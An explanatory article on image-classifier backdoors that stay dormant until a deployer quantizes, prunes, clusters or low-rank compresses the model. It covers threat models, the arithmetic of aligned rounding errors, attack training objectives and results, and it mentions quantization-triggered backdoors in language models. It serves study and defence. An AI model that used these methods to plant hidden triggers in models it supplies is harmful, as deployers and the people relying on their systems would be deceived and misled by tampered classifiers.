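# Image-classifier backdoors that stay dormant until pruning or quantization

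## Backdoors, compression and the gap between testing and deployment

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the classifier so that it gives an answer the attacker has chosen whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Some backdoors stay dormant until someone compresses the classifier to fit a phone or another small device. The released version ignores the trigger, and only the compressed version responds to it. Compression is routine, and the person doing it normally expects it to change only the model's size and speed. Researchers first demonstrated dormant backdoors in 2021, with two common forms of compression: quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, and pruning, which deletes some of them.

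### The ordinary backdoor

Most image classifiers are neural networks, layers of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each picture, the network computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Training means running the network on many labelled pictures and adjusting the weights until it makes few mistakes. This takes a lot of computing power, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a trained model.

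Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how a dishonest supplier could exploit that trust. The supplier copies some of the training pictures, stamps a small pattern on each copy, relabels the copies as the class the attacker wants (the target class), and trains the network on the originals and the copies together. Suppose the pattern is a white square in one corner and the target class is "airplane". The network learns to recognise objects from the untouched pictures and to associate the white square with "airplane" from the stamped ones. It still labels a photograph of a cat as a cat, but labels the same photograph as an airplane when the square is added.

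A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Its attack success rate is the share of images carrying the trigger that it assigns to the target class, usually excluding images that already belonged to that class. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues on US traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored model's average clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

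A buyer who tests this backdoored model on held-out pictures will find that its accuracy differs from a clean model's by less than one percentage point, because those pictures do not contain the trigger. Researchers responded by building detectors, programs that examine a finished model for signs of a hidden response to some small pattern. A backdoor that stays dormant until pruning or quantization is harder to find because it does not yet respond to its trigger.

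### What a deployer does to a model

The deployer is the person or company that puts a finished model to use. A model can be too large to deploy on a small device. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a trained model can take up a few hundred megabytes, while many connected devices have only a few megabytes of memory. The model's weights are normally 32-bit floating-point numbers, and low-power chips often cannot do floating-point arithmetic.

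Post-training quantization deals with both problems. It converts the finished model's numbers to a coarser format, usually 8-bit integers, without retraining. Google's guide to its LiteRT toolkit (formerly TensorFlow Lite), *Post-training quantization*, shows how to do this with a few lines of code that load the model, switch on the optimization setting, supply some sample pictures and convert the model. According to the guide, full 8-bit quantization makes a model four times smaller and at least three times faster.

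The conversion follows one formula:

Q(x) = round(x/s) + z

Here x is the original number, s is the scale (the step between neighbouring values in the coarse format), and z is the zero point, the integer that stands for zero. The device recovers an approximation of x by computing (Q − z) × s. For weights, z is commonly 0. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) calculate the scale as the difference between the largest and smallest weights, divided by 2⁸, because eight bits can express 256 values.

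Suppose the weights in one layer run from −0.64 to 0.64. The scale is then 1.28/256 = 0.005. A weight of 0.0437 divided by 0.005 gives 8.74, which rounds to 9. The device stores the integer 9, which stands for 9 × 0.005 = 0.045, so the weight has moved by 0.0013. No weight in this layer can move by more than half a step, or 0.0025, except those at the very edge of the range.

A weight of 0.0462 would also have become 9, just as 10.8 and 11.2 both round to 11 in an example from Ma and colleagues' paper. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model, which gives a malicious trainer some room to adjust the full-precision model without changing the quantized one.

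Coarser formats change the weights more. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a study of how quantization affects backdoor defences, covers both 8-bit and 4-bit integers. For 4-bit integers, it sets the step size by dividing the largest absolute weight by 7. In the example layer above, each step would be about 0.091, so the weight of 0.0437 would round to zero.

Weights stay fixed once training ends, so the toolkit can read their range directly from the model. Activations, the internal signals that pass from one layer to the next, vary with the picture, so their range is unknown until the model runs. To estimate it, the deployer runs a small calibration set of sample images through the model, and the toolkit records how large the activations become and sets their scale and zero point accordingly. Google suggests about 100 to 500 images from the training or validation data. A toolkit can also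 calculate activation ranges afresh for every picture, though this is slower. An attacker who supplies the model does not control which calibration images the deployer will pick, so Tian and colleagues designed their attack around the rounding of the weights alone.

Rounding sometimes reduces accuracy too much, particularly in small networks. The usual remedy is quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the network stays accurate once its weights are rounded. A malicious trainer can use the same technique to optimize what the model will do after quantization.

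Google tells deployers to check that the quantized model's accuracy is still acceptable. The guide includes no security test.

### Pruning, clustering and low-rank compression

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less exactly. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant, usually those with small magnitudes. In an image classifier, weights are grouped into small blocks called filters. The network slides each filter across the picture, or across the output of the previous layer, to produce a map of where some feature appears. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) introduced a simple procedure that adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter and deletes the filters with the smallest sums. It also deletes the maps those filters produced and the weights in the next layer that were applied to those maps. Removing the smallest filters worked better than removing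 the same number of random or large ones. The deployer also has to decide how much to prune from each layer, and automatic tools can search for a good division, given an overall target and some validation images.

Deleting whole filters gives a smaller network that ordinary hardware runs faster, but accuracy suffers if the deployer deletes many. Deleting scattered single weights reduces accuracy less but often brings no gain in speed, because graphics processors (GPUs) handle irregular gaps badly. A compromise is 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. The simplest method is to zero the two smallest in magnitude, so the group (0.31, −0.02, 0.07, −0.25) becomes (0.31, 0, 0, −0.25). The hardware then stores only the two remaining weights and a short code for their positions. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and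 colleagues, 2021) describes the Nvidia circuits that use this pattern, with up to twice the throughput on matrix multiplication and a storage saving of about 44% for 16-bit weights. The paper's procedure retrains the model after pruning to recover lost accuracy. *Compression Trinity* (2026), on compressing language models, describes the same format on Nvidia's later hardware.

Weight clustering replaces a group of similar weights with one shared value. For example, weights of 0.042, 0.046 and 0.050 in the same layer can all become 0.046. The device then stores a short table of shared values and an index for each weight. Deployers can combine clustering with pruning and quantization. TensorFlow's *Sparsity and cluster preserving quantization aware training (PCQAT) Keras example*, a tutorial for a standard toolkit, prunes a digit classifier, clusters the remaining weights, and then applies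 quantization-aware training.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, showed that low-rank compression can activate a dormant backdoor. Earlier work had shown this only for pruning and quantization. Low-rank compression works on a whole weight matrix at once. Any matrix W can be written as a sum σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each u and v is a direction and each σ is the strength of its term. Compression keeps only the k strongest terms. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers, while its 50 strongest terms take only about 100,000.

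### Four conditions and two ingredients

Tian and colleagues state the attacker's goal as four conditions on the full-size model f and the compressed model f̂. For every clean image x that the models might receive, with true class y, the attacker wants f(x) = y, f̂(x) = y, f(x_tr) = y and f̂(x_tr) = t, where x_tr is x with the trigger added and t is the target class.

| | Clean image | Image with the trigger |
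|---|---|---|
| Full-size model | Correct class | Correct class |
| Compressed model | Correct class | Target class |

In three of the four cells, the model behaves like one without a backdoor, and each helps the attacker avoid a different check. If the full-size model misclassified clean images, it would fail an ordinary accuracy test, and nobody would download it. If it responded to the trigger, it would be an ordinary backdoored model, which a good detector might catch. If the compressed model misclassified clean images, the deployer would take it for a bad conversion and discard it. Real models meet these conditions only approximately, so experimenters report clean accuracy and attack success rate for both versions.

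The deployer activates the backdoor once, by compressing the model, but the model misbehaves only when someone else later presents an image with the trigger. The trigger has no effect on the full-size model, and the compressed model still classifies ordinary images correctly.

Other writers use similar terms for different attacks. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) describes a backdoor that activates when someone makes a specific change to the weights, known only to the attacker. That attacker needs access to the model a second time, whereas a deployer who compresses a model can activate a compression backdoor unknowingly. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) uses the term "quantization-conditioned backdoor" for backdoors that quantization activates, and counts among its extensions some attacks on language models in which quantization alone brings out the harmful behaviour, with no trigger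 in the input.

### The trainer, the tester and the deployer

Tian and colleagues describe a setting with three parties. A malicious trainer controls all of training and uploads the finished model to a public repository. A tester, who may be the repository's maintainer or an independent service, runs the best available backdoor detectors, but sees only the full-size model and does not know that anyone will compress it. A deployer then downloads the model, relying on the tester's verdict, compresses it and checks its accuracy, but does not test it again for backdoors.

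The trainer does not control how the deployer compresses the model and has to guess. For quantization, Tian and colleagues assume that the deployer will use the standard 8-bit tool in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. For pruning, they assume that the trainer knows which tool and method the deployer will use, and knows either the exact share of the model the deployer will remove or a plausible range for it. The trainer could realistically know this, since there are only a few standard tools and a known memory limit on the device can reveal the pruning rate. The attacker must also find the applications that contain the model and show them trigger images, but the paper does not cover these steps.

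The least certain assumption behind these attacks is that someone tests the model for backdoors before compressing it. Tian and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that repositories did not commonly screen models for backdoors, though they expected that repositories soon would. Without screening, an attacker has little reason to make a backdoor dormant, because an ordinary one, such as the 2017 backdoor triggered by a yellow square, would also go undetected.

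In Ma and colleagues' scenario, the user inspects the downloaded model before converting it. They give three reasons why the user would inspect only the full-precision version. First, existing detectors expect 32-bit models, and some need internal information that is hard to extract from a converted TensorFlow Lite file. Second, running an 8-bit model on a desktop computer is very slow (about six seconds per image on their test machine) unless the user can build an emulator. Third, a user who converts one model into several formats would have to inspect each of them separately. The first two reasons would weaken as the tools improved. The argument also depends on the user being able to run a research detector on the original model but unable to adapt it to the converted file.

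If the deployer later discovers the backdoor, the attacker who supplied the model can also deny planting it by pointing out that the released model ignores the trigger.

### An old flaw in a new place

Security researchers call this kind of weakness "time-of-check, time-of-use". In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file, but the user swaps in a different file before the program opens it. The check was sound, but it applied to a different file from the one the program opened. Researchers have known about such flaws since the 1970s. Tian and colleagues say their attack is similar, because any difference between what is tested and what is used gives an attacker an opening.

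The comparison is good but not exact. In the textbook case, the attacker has to act in the short interval between check and use, and may miss it. Here the attacker has finished before the check begins, and the deployer unknowingly makes the swap days or years later. An earlier attack that Tian and colleagues cite is a closer comparison. It used large pictures whose content changed when a program shrank them to the size a classifier accepts, so that a flock of sheep became a wolf. Someone who inspected the large pictures would find nothing wrong with the training data.

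The comparison also suggests an obvious remedy, testing the model in the form in which it will run. Tian and colleagues recommended this in 2021. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) calls the problem the "validation–deployment gap" and likewise recommends certifying the final deployed configuration.

At least four research groups arrived at the idea in 2021. In April, Tian and colleagues, at Nanjing University and the University of Virginia, posted a paper covering both quantization and pruning. Ma and colleagues, most of them in Australia and China, followed in August with attacks on the toolkits that deployers use. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021), which describes a backdoor that normal quantization completes. The fourth group's paper appeared that year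 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to Ma and colleagues, their own preprint and the one by Tian's group came out before the other two papers.

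## Why small weight changes can activate a backdoor

A trainer can plant a dormant backdoor because compression follows a fixed rule and turns many different full-precision models into the same compressed model. The trainer can first choose how the compressed model should behave, including how it responds to the trigger, and then search the full-precision models that compress to it for one that ignores the trigger. The compressed model stays accurate on pictures without the trigger because the effects of the weight changes add up when the trigger is present, but otherwise mostly cancel or don't occur.

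The examples below use invented numbers to show how rounding, pruning and clustering can activate a backdoor. Each involves a single unit of a network, which multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products, and passes on a strong signal only if the total exceeds a threshold. For simplicity, every input is either on (1) or off (0).

### Rounding errors that add up

Suppose a unit has twenty inputs that equal 1 when a picture contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Each input has a weight of 0.051, so the trigger produces a total of 20 × 0.051 = 1.02. This is below the unit's threshold of 1.5, so the unit stays inactive. The deployer then quantizes the model with a scale of 0.1. Since 0.051/0.1 = 0.51, which rounds to 1, each weight becomes 0.1. Each weight has increased by only 0.049, but the total is now 2.0, which activates the unit. If the later layers treat its output as evidence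 for the target class, the trigger works.

Now suppose that ten of the weights are 0.051 and the other ten are 0.149. Their total is 0.51 + 1.49 = 2.0. All twenty weights again round to 0.1, but the total is still 2.0 because the ten errors of +0.049 cancel the ten errors of −0.049.

These two units are identical after quantization. Before quantization, only the second responds to the trigger, as in an ordinary backdoor. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1, so the full-precision total could be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.0 without changing the quantized unit. To keep the backdoor dormant until quantization, the trainer only has to pick weights that keep this total below 1.5.

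Ordinary pictures leave these twenty inputs off, so the errors in their weights have no effect on them. Real networks rarely separate the two kinds of picture so neatly, but the trainer has a second option. Where ordinary pictures do use an input, the errors can cancel, as they did in the mixed set of weights. In general, rounding changes a unit's total by

Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + … + Δwₙxₙ

where Δwᵢ is the error in the i-th weight and xᵢ is the strength of the i-th input. The errors are the same for every picture, but the inputs differ. A trainer who wants a dormant backdoor needs this sum to be large for pictures with the trigger and close to zero for the rest.

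If nobody has arranged the weights, rounding errors are positive about as often as they are negative, so they partly cancel. Twenty random errors at a scale of 0.1 typically add up to about 0.13, compared with 0.98 for the twenty aligned ones. The gap is wider in units with more inputs, because the sum of aligned errors grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the sum of random errors grows only with the square root of that number. With 2,000 inputs, the sums would be 98 and about 1.3. This is why deployers can normally quantize a model that nobody has tampered with without much trouble.

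Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020) showed in *Up or Down?* how much the direction of rounding matters in networks without backdoors. They rounded only the first layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, to 4 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gave 52.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes. Choosing up or down at random gave an average of 52.1% over 100 attempts. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.1%, the same as guessing. If the weights are spread evenly between steps, rounding them all up produces errors only about 1.4 times as large as random rounding does, so most of the damage must come from the errors all having the same sign.

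The random attempts also varied considerably. The best reached 63.1%, and 48 of the 100 beat rounding to nearest. Nagel and colleagues explain this with a toy network of two weights, in which errors a and b increase the training loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answers are) in proportion to a² + b² + ab. Two errors of +0.05 give 0.0075, but changing one to −0.05 reduces this to 0.0025, a third as much, even though the errors are the same size.

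The ResNet-18 experiment destroyed accuracy on everything, which is no use to an attacker. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied models in which a trainer had planted a dormant backdoor, using the attack that Ma and colleagues designed for mobile toolkits. According to their analysis, the trainer learns full-precision weights whose rounding errors push the model towards a backdoored one. To test this, they reversed the direction of rounding in the tenth of the network with the largest errors, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. Reversing the smallest errors helped less. Clean accuracy held up fairly well at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the results fluctuated and accuracy could drop severely.

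A weight with a large rounding error lies close to the midpoint between two permitted values. Reversing its rounding therefore changes the sign of the error but barely changes its size. For example, the weight of 0.051 would move down by 0.051 instead of up by 0.049. The result is good evidence that the direction of the errors activates the backdoor.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* supports this with a test on a language model. The paper subtracts a multiple of the rounding errors from the weights before quantizing them, to steer the model away from the backdoor. A multiple of 0.2 to 0.4 worked best. Shuffling the errors within each layer, which preserves their overall size but scrambles their direction, raised the best multiple to about 0.8. Direction clearly mattered, but the shuffled errors still weakened the backdoor somewhat, so a large enough random change can also disrupt the trainer's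 setup. The paper also measured how close the models were to the attacker's goal. Quantization moved backdoored models closer on prompt after prompt, but moved clean models only slightly and in no consistent direction.

*Purifying Quantization-Conditioned Backdoors via Layer-Wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li et al., 2024) found that quantizing a backdoored image classifier shifts its activations more on images with the trigger than on images without it. We would expect this from the sum above.

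The choice of rounding directions alone can create a backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes an attack that leaves training unchanged and only chooses which weights round up and which round down. The attack created a backdoor without reducing accuracy. However, this attacker controls the quantization itself, which is a much stronger position than that of someone who only uploads a model.

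A wrong guess about the deployer's settings can defeat the attack. If the scale were 0.11 instead of 0.1, dividing the weight of 0.051 by it would give 0.46, which rounds to 0. All twenty weights would become 0, so the quantized unit would not respond to the trigger. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* notes that small differences in rounding or scaling can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. The usual rule for setting the scale helps the attacker because it calculates the scale from the weights, which the trainer chose.

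When Ma and colleagues reported their attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, the team confirmed that the general design of post-training quantization makes the attack possible and that changing the team's own implementation could not prevent it.

### Pruning and clustering

Pruning can activate a backdoor by removing the weights that were suppressing it. Suppose a unit has weights of 1.0, 0.9, −0.8 and −0.7, and the trigger sets all four inputs to 1. The total is 0.4. Under 2:4 sparsity, the deployer keeps the two weights of largest magnitude, 1.0 and 0.9, which raises the total to 1.9. If the unit's threshold is 1, the trigger activates it only after pruning.

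Here too, many full-precision units compress to the same one. The third and fourth weights could have any values with magnitudes below 0.9, and pruning would still keep only 1.0 and 0.9. The trainer can build the backdoor with the weights that pruning keeps and cancel it with the weights that pruning removes. *Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an attack on 2:4 sparsity, with a formal guarantee that pruning restores the backdoored model.

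Deleting the two weights is a much larger change than the rounding in the earlier example. As vectors, the rounding errors had a length of 0.049 × √20 = 0.22, whereas the deleted weights have a length of √(0.8² + 0.7²) = 1.06. The weight of −0.8 is small only compared with 0.9 and 1.0, and its magnitude does not indicate whether it supports the other weights or works against them.

Clustering replaces the weights in a group with their mean. Suppose a tool groups weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, so each becomes 0.35. If the trigger activates only the first three inputs, the sum of their weights rises from 0.6 to 1.05. For an ordinary image that activates all four, the sum stays at 1.4. If the tool could use enough shared values, it would give 0.8 its own group, so the attacker has to guess how many values the deployer will allow.

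### How small a change is too small

Evans and Tanner approached the problem from the other side and asked how large a change in the weights has to be before it can alter a prediction at all. Their answer applies to one picture at a time. If compression changes the predicted class of a picture that the model had classified correctly, then

γ ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) · L · ‖Δθ‖_p

The symbols have these meanings:

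- γ is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the next highest score.
- θ is the list of all the model's weights, and Δθ is the list of changes that compression makes to them.
- ‖Δθ‖_p is the size of that list. To calculate it, raise the absolute value of each change to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. The number p can be anything from 1 upwards, and with p = 2 this is ordinary length, √(Δθ₁² + Δθ₂² + …).
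- L is a limit on how quickly the scores can move. A change of size 1 in the weights moves the list of scores for this picture by at most L, measured in the same way. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.

For the prediction to flip, the correct class's lead over some other class has to shrink from at least γ to zero or less. By the definition of L, the whole list of scores can move by at most L‖Δθ‖_p. With p = 2, the lead shrinks most when the correct class's score falls by L‖Δθ‖₂/√2 and the other class's score rises by the same amount. The lead can therefore shrink by at most √2 · L‖Δθ‖₂, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

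For example, let p = 2, γ = 4 and L = 20. A flip requires 4 ≤ √2 × 20 × ‖Δθ‖₂, so ‖Δθ‖₂ must be at least 4/28.3 ≈ 0.141. A smaller change cannot flip the prediction, however the trainer chose the weights.

Rounding moves each weight by at most half the scale s, but these small changes can add up to a large one across the model. If all d weights use the same scale, the largest possible overall change is (s/2)√d. For a million weights, √d is 1,000, so a scale of 0.001 allows a change of up to 0.5. That exceeds 0.141, the minimum for a flip, so a flip is possible. A scale of 0.0002 allows at most 0.1, which is too small for a flip. The safe limit is a scale of about 0.00028. At the scale of 0.005 in the earlier 8-bit example, the change could reach 2.5, almost eighteen times the minimum.

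### The exact answer for one layer

The bound takes no account of which weights change. For changes confined to a single layer, Evans and Tanner worked out the smallest one that produces a chosen set of scores:

ΔW* = ΔZ · R†

R holds the layer's inputs, with one column for each image. ΔZ holds the changes to the layer's outputs needed for the network to give the new scores. R† is the pseudoinverse of R, which exists even when R has no inverse. W is the layer's weight matrix, and ΔW* is the smallest change to W that produces ΔZ.

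For a single picture, the smallest weight change that works has size ‖Δz‖/‖r‖, where r is the column of incoming signals and Δz is the required change in the output. If ‖r‖ is 10 and ‖Δz‖ is 2, the weights need to change by 0.2. A trigger that doubled the strength of the signals would halve that figure, so the attacker benefits from a trigger that excites the layer strongly.

The formula also shows how a weight change can alter one picture's class without altering others'. For a single picture, ΔW* equals Δz·rᵀ/‖r‖², where rᵀ is r written as a row. This weight change shifts the layer's output for another picture, with signals r′, by Δz multiplied by (r·r′)/‖r‖². If r′ is perpendicular to r, r·r′ is zero and the output does not change, so the weight change affects only pictures whose signals overlap with those of the first.

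With several pictures, one can require those with the trigger to change class and the clean ones to keep exactly the same scores. This is impossible if the signals for a picture with the trigger are a weighted sum of the signals for some clean pictures, because keeping the clean pictures' outputs fixed would then fix its output too. A distinctive trigger such as a white square makes such a weighted sum unlikely.

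Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorted points on a plane into four classes. They trained one layer at a time to flip a prediction while penalising large changes. Every successful flip used a change at least as large as the formula's minimum, and in the last two layers the change was within about 7% of it (0.110 against 0.104, and 0.112 against 0.105). The first layer needed a change about four times as large as the fourth did.

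The exact result relies on being able to recover the layer's output from the scores, at least for small changes. Common components of image classifiers prevent this. Pooling, for example, keeps only the maximum or average of several numbers. The formula can still give a change that works, but it may not be the smallest one. Compression also usually changes many layers at once. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing changes in more layers never increases the total change needed, so the figure for one layer can overstate how much change an attacker requires.

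The formula gives the minimum size of a successful change. Rounding does not produce the ideal change ΔW* by itself, so the trainer still has to arrange the weights to make the compression tool's errors point in roughly the right direction.

### The low-rank condition

Low-rank compression keeps the k strongest terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ of a weight matrix and discards the rest, so the discarded part and its effect are known exactly. Two matrices with the same k strongest terms compress to the same matrix, even if their other terms differ. A trainer can therefore put the weights that suppress the backdoor in the terms that compression will discard.

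Evans and Tanner apply this to the last layer of a classifier, which turns a list of signals h into the class scores. Let e be a list with 1 in the position of the correct class, −1 in the position of its closest rival and 0 everywhere else. The margin is then eᵀWh. Keeping only k terms reduces it by

D_k = Σ σᵢ (eᵀuᵢ)(vᵢᵀh), with the sum running over the discarded terms i > k

and the prediction flips if D_k is greater than the original margin. Each discarded term contributes the product of its strength σᵢ, the extent to which it separates the two classes (eᵀuᵢ), and the extent to which the picture activates it (vᵢᵀh). If either of the last two is zero for every discarded term, the margin does not change. A clean picture that barely activates the discarded terms loses little, while a picture with the trigger can lose its whole margin.

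One example is a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of small images, with a backdoor that low-rank compression activates. Its last layer has ten terms. For one clean image, the margin was 19.24, and dropping the weakest term reduced it by 4.34. For one image with the trigger, the margin was 8.21, and dropping the same term reduced it by 16.74, enough to flip the prediction. Dropping three more terms made little further difference, bringing the total reductions to 6.00 for the clean image and 15.06 for the one with the trigger. In this example, the weakest term provided most of the suppression of the backdoor.

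Averages over 50,000 samples show the same pattern as these two pictures. With six terms kept, the discarded part made up 33% of the squared size of the last layer's output on clean data and 58% on data with the trigger. In the direction of the target class, its share was 1% on clean data and 34% on data with the trigger.

The condition compares the correct class only with the class that scores second in the full-size model, but compression could lift some other class above both. To be sure that a prediction will survive compression, one has to repeat the calculation for every other class. This matters for a dormant backdoor because the target class may not rank second before compression.

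### What the bound certifies on a real network

The bound for general changes is much less precise. Evans and Tanner tested it on a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that pruning activates, using one image with a margin of 2.55. They estimated L at about 563, then pruned the model by different amounts and compared the actual drop in margin with the largest drop the bound allows.

| Weights pruned | Largest loss of margin the bound allows | Margin after pruning | Prediction |
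|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | Unchanged |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | Unchanged |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | Unchanged |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | Unchanged |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | Flipped |

At 10%, the bound rules out a flip, because 1.61 is less than the margin. From 11% it no longer does, but the prediction held until 17%. By then the bound allowed the margin to fall by 72.87, but it actually fell by 5.38. The bound is loose because L describes the worst direction for a change of a given size, and pruning happened to change the weights in a much less harmful direction. The gap was smaller on the language model Phi-2. The bound guaranteed unchanged outputs on the tested samples down to about rank 2,100 of 2,560, and an approximate version of the exact formula put the limit at about 1,900.

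Even the guarantee at 10% is better read as a well-founded estimate for this picture than as a proof, because it depends on the value of L. Evans and Tanner estimate L from how sensitive the scores are to tiny changes around the original weights. Sensitivity can be greater further away, and because the layers of a network multiply one another's effects, no single L holds for every possible set of weights. A strict proof would need a limit on sensitivity that covers all the weights between the original model and the compressed one. That limit would be at least as high as the true sensitivity at the original weights, and probably much higher, so it would rule out fewer flips.

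A more basic difficulty in using the bound against dormant backdoors is that both the margin and L depend on the picture. A deployer can calculate them for clean pictures but not for pictures with the trigger, which only the attacker knows. A model could therefore satisfy the bound on every picture the deployer has and still give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. In the low-rank example, the picture with the trigger had less than half the margin of the clean one, so results for clean pictures may make a model look safer than it is.

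A failed test does not indicate a backdoor, because the formula contains no trigger or target class and applies equally to clean models. Ordinary rounding may change the predicted class of a blurred photograph that a model only just classifies correctly. At typical 8-bit scales, the maximum rounding error is large enough that many clean models would fail the test on many harmless pictures. The bound can show that a given change is too small to alter a given prediction, but if the change is larger, determining whether someone planted a backdoor requires other evidence.

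## Training experiments on quantization

In 2021, two research groups showed that a trainer can produce a dormant backdoor by optimizing for it directly. Tian and colleagues used PyTorch's standard 8-bit quantizer, and Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, tested formats from 8 bits down to 4. Both groups combined the behaviour they wanted before and after quantization into a single training objective, then trained the model on it as usual. This worked in most of their tests, but the backdoor could stay dormant if a deployer quantized the model differently from what the attacker expected.

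### One set of weights, two models

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy. If the network gives the wanted class probability p, the loss is −ln p. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9.

To build a dormant backdoor, the attacker adds up losses from two versions of the same model: the full-precision model f, and a copy f̂ made by quantizing the current weights of f. For each training image, Tian and colleagues minimize

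(1 − β)·l(f(x), y) + β·l(f(x_tr), y) + α·[(1 − γ)·l(f̂(x), y) + γ·l(f̂(x_tr), t)]

Here l is the cross-entropy, x is the image, y is its correct class, x_tr is the image with the trigger, and t is the target class. The constants α, β and γ weight each term.

| Term | Small when |
|---|---|
| l(f(x), y) | The full-precision model classifies the clean image correctly |
| l(f(x_tr), y) | The full-precision model ignores the trigger |
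| l(f̂(x), y) | The quantized copy classifies the clean image correctly |
| l(f̂(x_tr), t) | The quantized copy gives the target class when the trigger is present |

Suppose the image is a cat, the target class is "airplane", and a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever of these two classes it predicts and 0.001 to the other. For a clean model, l(f̂(x_tr), t) is 6.9, because its quantized copy still predicts "cat" when the white square is present. For an ordinary backdoored model, l(f(x_tr), y) is 6.9, because it already predicts "airplane" at full precision. All four terms are 0.01 only for a model with a dormant backdoor.

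The objective used by Hong and colleagues is similar:

l(f(x), y) + λ Σ [α·l(f(x_tr), y) + β·l(f̂_b(x_tr), t)]

The sum runs over several bit-widths b, such as 8, 7, 6 and 5, so the same weights have to produce a backdoor in several formats. This objective does not reward the quantized copy for classifying clean images correctly, so the attacker relies on quantization mostly preserving clean accuracy. It generally did. One backdoored ResNet18 classified 93.3% of clean images correctly at full precision and 91.4% at 8 bits.

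Both groups trained only one network. The training program makes a new quantized copy from that network's weights at every step, so the attacker releases one ordinary-looking file. Ma and colleagues, who attacked mobile toolkits, trained in two stages instead of using a joint objective.

### Getting a gradient past rounding

At each training step, the program calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere for the quantized copy. With a scale of 0.1, for example, weights of 0.030 and 0.031 both become 0, so a slight move changes nothing in that copy. The two loss terms for the quantized copy would therefore have no influence on training.

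Both groups borrowed the solution, called the straight-through estimator, from quantization-aware training. The program rounds the weights when it runs the quantized copy, but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left each weight unchanged.

Suppose a weight of 0.030 rounds to 0, and a larger rounded weight would make the quantized copy respond more strongly to the trigger. The true gradient for the full-precision weight is zero, because a tiny change to it leaves the rounded weight at 0. The straight-through estimator uses the gradient for the rounded weight instead, so the program raises the full-precision weight to, say, 0.035. The weight still rounds to 0 and the quantized copy stays the same, but the next steps push in the same direction. Once the weight passes 0.05, it rounds to 0.1 and the quantized copy changes abruptly. The estimated gradient is wrong at each small step, but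 this does little harm because the steps add up in a useful direction.

Meanwhile, the full-precision terms have an exact gradient, and they may push the same weight down, because a larger weight would make the full-precision model respond to the trigger too. A weight just above the midpoint, such as 0.051, is a good compromise because the full-precision model uses 0.051 while the quantized model uses 0.1. Such training can therefore produce the aligned rounding errors that activate a backdoor. This explanation is consistent with a later result by Li and colleagues, who nearly eliminated such a backdoor by reversing only the largest rounding errors.

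### High average success, uneven runs

Tian and colleagues tested three networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, on two sets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as cats and airplanes. GTSRB has more than 50,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a white square. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained five models, each with a different target class, and quantized them to 8 bits using 1,000 random training images for calibration.

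The April 2021 preprint tests two versions of the attack. The main results come from a version that also trains the full-precision model to imitate a clean one, to make the backdoor harder to detect. An appendix covers a simpler version that uses only the objective above. The simpler version has higher success rates, so two papers can quote quite different figures for what looks like the same experiment. The table gives averages over the five models, with standard deviations for attack success. The clean accuracy figures are for the main version.

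| Data | Network | Clean accuracy, before → after quantization | Attack success after quantization, main version | Attack success after quantization, simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.6% → 92.2% | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 99.8% ± 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.7% → 93.4% | 80.0% ± 37.2 | 99.1% ± 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 91.9% → 91.4% | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 98.4% ± 2.6 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 97.3% → 97.0% | 88.1% ± 19.8 | 99.8% ± 0.1 |
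| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 98.5% → 98.3% | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
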